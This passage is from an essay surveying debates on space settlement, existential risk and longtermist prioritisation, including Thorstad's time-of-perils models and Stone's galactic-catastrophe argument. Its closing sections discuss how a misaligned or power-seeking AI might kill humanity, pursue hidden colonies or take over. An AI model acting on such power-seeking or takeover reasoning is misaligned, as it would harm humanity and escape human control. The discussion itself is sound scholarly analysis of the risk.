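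Gottlieb is less convincing about asteroids. Deudney warns that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one toward it. Gottlieb replies that bases across the Solar System could intercept natural asteroids sooner, so the risk of deliberate strikes might rise while the total risk fell. But the natural risk is already very small. Ćirković gives the traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a one in 100 million chance of wiping out humanity in any year, and even a perfect defense could not reduce the yearly risk of extinction by more than that. If settlement raised the yearly chance of a deliberate strike of the same size by two in 100 million, humanity would be worse off.

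### Whether anyone could correct mistakes

The dispute depends heavily on how far away a government can keep control. Gottlieb uses a 2019 estimate by Kevin Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and concluded that a government can tolerate a delay of about three months for a one-way message and about six months for an army to arrive. Since nothing travels faster than light, by this estimate no government could control anything more than about six light-months away.

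Mars is well within this limit for messages, and the Mariner 7 probe reached Mars in 128 days in 1969. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, more than eight times the limit. Even a ship that somehow traveled at one and a half times the speed of light would take more than two and a half years to get there.

Four empires are a small sample, and people who lived for centuries might tolerate slower government. Ćirković similarly compares delays of years or decades between neighboring stars to those in ancient empires. Kohler's figures do not support the comparison, because a message to Proxima Centauri would take about 17 times as long as his maximum. But Ćirković is right that delays within the Solar System are trivial by historical standards, and that Torres should have treated a town on Mars differently from a colony in another galaxy. Kovic's remedy, better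 governance, could work on Mars even if it would not work between stars.

Ćirković accuses Kovic of fear-mongering for writing "before it is too late," and asks what exactly it would be too late for. Kohler's limit also suggests one answer, which is that it would be too late for rules once colonists had passed that limit. How urgent this is depends on how soon anyone could make the journey.

Ćirković also objects to the idea of "reactionary colonies." He thinks it is arrogant to judge people who will live centuries or millennia from now by today's ideology, just as it is a mistake for historians to judge the past by present standards. In Kovic's scenario, however, the standards come from a morally better future, not from today. The criticism would be fair if Kovic were worried about unfamiliar customs, but his concern is needless suffering. Ćirković also accepts that some moral standards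 are not temporary. In his reply to Torres, he calls slavery inherently immoral, and that judgment presumably applies to slavery in future space colonies too.

Ćirković aims his argument against delay mainly at other critics, who say that humanity should settle space later. He compares them to people who want to postpone action on climate change because it will be cheaper in the future. Both groups, he says, assume that their descendants will be richer and more capable, but a catastrophe during the delay could make those descendants poorer. He also argues that there will always be problems on Earth, so waiting until humanity has solved them means waiting forever.

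The comparison with climate change is only partly right. Greenhouse gases build up while governments wait, so delay makes the problem worse. Postponing a colony does no such damage, and people can still found it later. Delay is dangerous only if an early colony would have saved humanity from a disaster that struck in the meantime. Lo Sapio (2026), in *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle*, avoids some of this dispute by defending a compromise that allows investment in settlement as a supplement to protecting Earth, provided that it does not weaken that protection.

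Edwards accepts many of Kovic's worries about ordinary colonies and proposes a different kind of colony. Ships would carry frozen embryos and seeds to planets around other stars, where artificial wombs would bring the embryos to term and androids would raise the children. He is replying to the philosopher Konrad Szocik, who prefers colonies on the Moon or Mars, and uses Kovic's categories to compare the two plans.

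Edwards argues that embryo missions would reduce all three of Kovic's risks. They would cost far less than a Martian city, so they would hardly compete with work on existing dangers. Androids would introduce animals first and could delay further human births if infants fell ill, and a ship could hold off landing if it found native life. The colonies would be too far from Earth and from each other to fight. He adds that waiting carries its own prioritization risk, because a civilization that declines may never regain the ability to launch such missions.

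Edwards's argument about war is persuasive, but his other arguments are less so. He gives no cost estimates to support his claim about money. He hopes for a chain of living worlds across the galaxy, but Kovic thinks filling new planets with animals is one way settlers could cause astronomical suffering. The children would start with whatever values programmers had given the androids. If those values were bad, or the children grew up miserable without human parents, Earth would find out years later and could send only advice.

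Irreversible steps of this kind are the target of *The Case Against The Stars*, which the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt published in 2026 after a research internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. Peppiatt argues that nobody should take a step now if all of the following are true:

1. The step is effectively irreversible.
2. It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
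4. Waiting would not sacrifice comparable benefits.

The argument does not require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, only that it be reliably above zero. Nor does it depend on how suffering is weighed, since almost everyone would call some outcomes catastrophic. In a comment on the book, Peppiatt explains that the irreversible steps include sending microbes to other stars, launching self-replicating probes and founding independent colonies that can expand further. Settlement within the Solar System remains an option because governments may be able to control it more reliably, which fits Kohler's estimate.

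Peppiatt's rule is hard to apply in practice because the self-sufficient Martian colony that the insurance argument requires may one day launch its own starships. It might therefore prohibit the colonies that are most useful as insurance, unless Earth could stop them from expanding.

Ćirković and Edwards would reject the fourth condition, since they think humanity could die out or lose its technology while it waits. Their objection has some force over thousands of years, but it is much weaker for the next few decades, when no colony around another star could yet save anyone. The third condition raises a different problem, because if no government can ever control a colony more than six light-months away, the catastrophe may never become reliably preventable and the delay would become permanent.

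As a possible way around this, Forethought suggests sending enforcement along with the colonists. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI, stronger than anything the colonists could build, which would stop them from seizing other people's resources, threatening the rest of the universe or causing astronomical suffering. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked. The AI could receive new rules by radio, and Forethought would consider delaying the first launches until people had thought carefully about the rules.

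This would meet Peppiatt's third condition if it worked, but creating the enforcer would itself be irreversible. A bad set of rules might last forever, and a flaw shared by every copy could endanger all the colonies at once. Forethought acknowledges both problems and says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those narrow rules.

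## What the dispute implies for prioritizing AI risk

Many longtermists prioritize AI safety because they think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. They estimate the value of reducing this risk by multiplying the reduction by the number of future lives. If the future would hold 10²⁴ lives, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 10¹⁵ lives in expectation. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the future, so anyone who doubts that the future is so valuable has a reason to doubt prioritizing AI safety.

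Kovic raises two such doubts. He argues that a settled future could contain more harm than good, and he thinks colonies are very unlikely to reduce existential risk. The implications for AI safety are inferred from these claims, and the people who worked out the mathematics were not responding to him. Kovic ranks preventing extinction above settling space, which favors AI safety work.

### If the future is bad on balance

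Suppose a settled future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad. Its expected value is then still astronomical, at a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. If the bad future would be twice as bad as the good one is good, the expected value is negative, and preventing extinction makes things worse in expectation. Kovic's aberration risks therefore threaten the case for AI safety mainly if they are likely and severe enough to make the expected value negative. He gives no probabilities, so he has not shown that they are.

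Human extinction might not leave the universe empty. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) point out that aliens, another species from Earth or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead, perhaps with worse results. A pessimist about the human future should therefore compare it with whatever would replace it. If humans would create a future worth −10 and an uncontrolled AI would create one worth −50, preventing the AI's takeover would still be an improvement of 40.

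Survival also lets humanity decide later, with more knowledge, whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little, because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make today.

### If the danger never falls

Surviving this century is astronomically valuable only if humanity then lasts a very long time. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how strongly the value of survival depends on how long humanity lasts. His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r.

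If humanity survives this century, it will last 1/r centuries on average, counting this one, so survival is worth v/r. Now suppose a safety program cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, and the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

If the risk is the same every century, halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and eliminating this century's risk gains only one century's worth. The level of risk makes no difference because a higher risk gives the program more to prevent but leaves a shorter future to protect. With ten billion lives per century and a risk of 20%, the expected future contains 40 billion lives, 1/2,500 of the Earthbound estimate of 10¹⁴.

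The result changes if the risk falls after this century. Let v be the value of a century and s the risk in each later century. Surviving this century is then worth v/s. A program that cuts this century's risk r by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so it gains fr × v/s. For example, cutting the risk from 20% to 10% gains a tenth of v/s.

| Risk in each later century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% |
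|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 0.5v |
| 1% | 100v | 10v |
| 0.1% | 1,000v | 100v |
| 0.01% | 10,000v | 1,000v |

Someone who thinks today's risk is high needs the time of perils hypothesis to show that reducing it has astronomical value. The perilous period must also be short, because in a long one another disaster will probably kill everyone anyway. Thorstad considers a case where the risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.01% per century afterward. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains 160 centuries of value if the period lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten, and three if it lasts twenty.

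Growth in the value of future centuries is not enough to save the argument if risk stays high. If a century's value grew with the cube of the time elapsed, as resources do in Tarsney's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain only about 60 times the present century's value at an otherwise constant risk of 20% per century, compared with about 75 million times at 0.2%.

Critics object that a constant later risk is a strong assumption. In a comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, one reader observes that even a constant risk of 0.01% per century leaves practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the model rules out enormous stakes only for someone nearly certain that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero.

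Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 95% chance that later risk is 1% per century and a 5% chance that it is one in a million. Surviving this century is then worth about 50,000 centuries of value, nearly all of it from the safer possibility. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% gains about 5,000 centuries of value, compared with ten if later risk were certain to be 1% per century. Rendall's figure is a subjective judgment, but even with a 0.5% chance of lasting safety, the gain is about 500 centuries.

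Thorstad replies that nobody has given a good reason to expect a steep fall in risk. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad's reply implies that a government that now represents 5% of the world's people would have only twenty times the stake in human survival if it represented everyone, and he thinks risk would have to fall by much more than that. He also discusses an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad objects that the most feared dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that governments seldom spend as wisely as the model assumes. These are good objections to particular arguments, but they do not justify being nearly certain that the risk will stay high.

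### Whether settlement would make humanity safer

Settling space might also reduce existential risk. Thorstad accepts that colonies would protect humanity from natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk from these over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Pessimists worry most about engineered diseases and misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), and a few Martian colonies would do little to stop either. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning before a disaster spread to them, but they probably won't exist for millennia, which is too late to keep the perilous period short. This argument supports Kovic's doubt about colonies, although Thorstad does not rely on his work.

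Rendall answers in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that some colonies might survive by hiding. A misaligned AI could reach a distant colony by radio only if someone there was listening. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity. They might cut off all contact, perhaps using their own superintelligent AI to enforce the ban. With enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

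A commenter replied that a hostile AI doesn't need anyone to be listening, because it could send killer probes more easily than people can send colonists. Rendall thinks an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits in the outer Solar System. But an AI that killed everyone on Earth to turn all available resources into computing power would have the same reason to go to Pluto, which a spacecraft can reach in ten years. Hiding seems more promising around other stars, but hermits there would preserve humanity without filling the galaxy, unless their descendants began expanding again.

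Expansion could also create danger. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists catastrophes that might destroy a whole galactic civilization. They include self-replicating weapons, hostile superintelligence and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. The inhabitants of any star system might start one, deliberately or by accident. Stone argues that even a tiny chance per system becomes a near-certainty over billions of systems and years. In a later comment, however, Stone said the "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.

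Toby Ord offered a simple model of the trade-off in a comment on Stone's post. In it, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail.

| Planets | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | about 10% |
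| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | about 1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

Humanity is safest with six planets. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection.

Ord adds that in the worst case, settling more star systems might gain nothing in expected value. Suppose only the one-in-a-million danger remains. A hundred planets then face a total risk of about one in 10,000 per century, so their civilization lasts 10,000 centuries on average, for a total of a million planet-centuries. A thousand planets last about 1,000 centuries and also total a million, so expansion would only use up the same expected total sooner. Another commenter, David Mathers, concludes that if Stone is right, preventing extinction now is worth much less on longtermist grounds than it would otherwise be.

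Several people replied to Stone in the same discussion. A commenter named Buck suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law, much as Forethought later proposed. Lukas Finnveden expects very capable AI to exist long before interstellar settlement, which would leave plenty of time to find such solutions if people can align it with human aims. He also thinks defense is probably easier than attack, because a distant attacker must concentrate energy on a small target that the defender can keep moving unpredictably. Dodging would not help against vacuum decay, but Finnveden notes that the survey behind Stone's estimate gave a much lower chance that technology could ever trigger it.

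Michael St Jules objected that the risks are less independent than Stone assumes. If the laws of physics rule out a catastrophe, a billion star systems are as safe from it as one. If there is a 50% chance that they allow it, its probability cannot exceed 50%, however many systems people settle. This weakens Stone's conclusion a good deal, because if there is a substantial chance that the universe is safe, the future keeps a substantial share of its expected value.

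Stone (2026) returned to the problem in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* and suggested solutions. Galactic catastrophes become likely when actors in space are powerful, numerous and free to diverge from one another, so humanity could try to prevent any one of these conditions. It might limit the resources each civilization controls, send the same AI to every star, or keep people at home while machines gather energy elsewhere. Stone's estimate of the probability that such catastrophes are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies between 20% and 70%. Stone considers AI alignment and general efforts to put the world on a better path the most practical response for now.

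### Why the dispute may still favor work on AI

If a government had to choose between building a Martian city and preventing an AI catastrophe this century, Kovic's prioritization risk would be a reason to prevent the catastrophe. A misaligned AI would probably reach the city too, so building it would not be a substitute for prevention. Gottlieb also expects superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it, to arrive before settlement or alongside it, so self-sufficient colonies might not exist when humanity needed them.

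AI differs from most other dangers because humanity may face the worst of it only once. Rendall contrasts it with asteroids and nuclear war, which remain a threat as long as humanity is exposed to them. If AI accounts for most of the present danger and people survive its arrival, the risk may fall sharply even if nobody settles space. A benevolent superintelligence with a permanent lead over its rivals might even suppress the other dangers, though the same lead would be disastrous if the AI had bad values. In Thorstad's model, lowering later risk from 1% to 0.01% per century makes survival a hundred times as valuable. His paper leaves open whether AI could end the time of perils in this way.

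Thorstad has separate doubts about how dangerous AI is. A leading argument for the danger is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that money also helps with most goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument works only if AI systems would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want, and he thinks its defenders have not shown that they would.

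As part of his case, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect people with tumors to speed up the research. This shows that a language model can give the right moral reasons, but not that a much more capable agent would act on them when it could gain by ignoring them. If Thorstad is right, AI safety deserves less priority whatever the future in space is like.

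An AI takeover might not prevent expansion into space. One of Stone's critics expects a superintelligence to take over the world before humans become spacefaring, because building an AI that can develop space is easier than settling space without one. The takeover would then determine who settled the galaxy and for what purpose. This is a different kind of loss from an asteroid strike, which might leave no one to settle space.

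Preventing extinction is therefore a different goal from shaping what AI systems and the people who control them value. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a settled future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. Raising the chance of survival to 90% adds no expected value, because the good and bad futures cancel out. If the chance of survival stays at 80%, making the good future 60% likely given survival, instead of 50%, raises expected value by 16. Someone who shares Kovic's fear that digital minds will suffer could reasonably care less about survival and more about what AI systems will do if humanity survives.

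Making AI obedient would not be enough, because an obedient AI serves whoever controls it. Extremists with such an AI might found one of Kovic's reactionary colonies without recruiting many settlers. The rules for the first interstellar missions matter for the same reason. Stone warns that these missions could leave before anyone has built an aligned superintelligence, and wants them banned until adequate governance exists. An early launch might still be reversible, since faster ships could probably overtake the first slow ones.

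Persistent danger would reduce the value of both goals. Good values do little for the far future if civilization soon dies out, and Thorstad suggests that his models lower the value of most efforts to improve the long-term future. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be so cost-effective that its benefits to people alive today justify it. Even in his simplest model, cutting this century's risk by a thousandth of its current level is worth a thousandth of a century of human life. With ten billion lives per century, that is equivalent to ten million lives.
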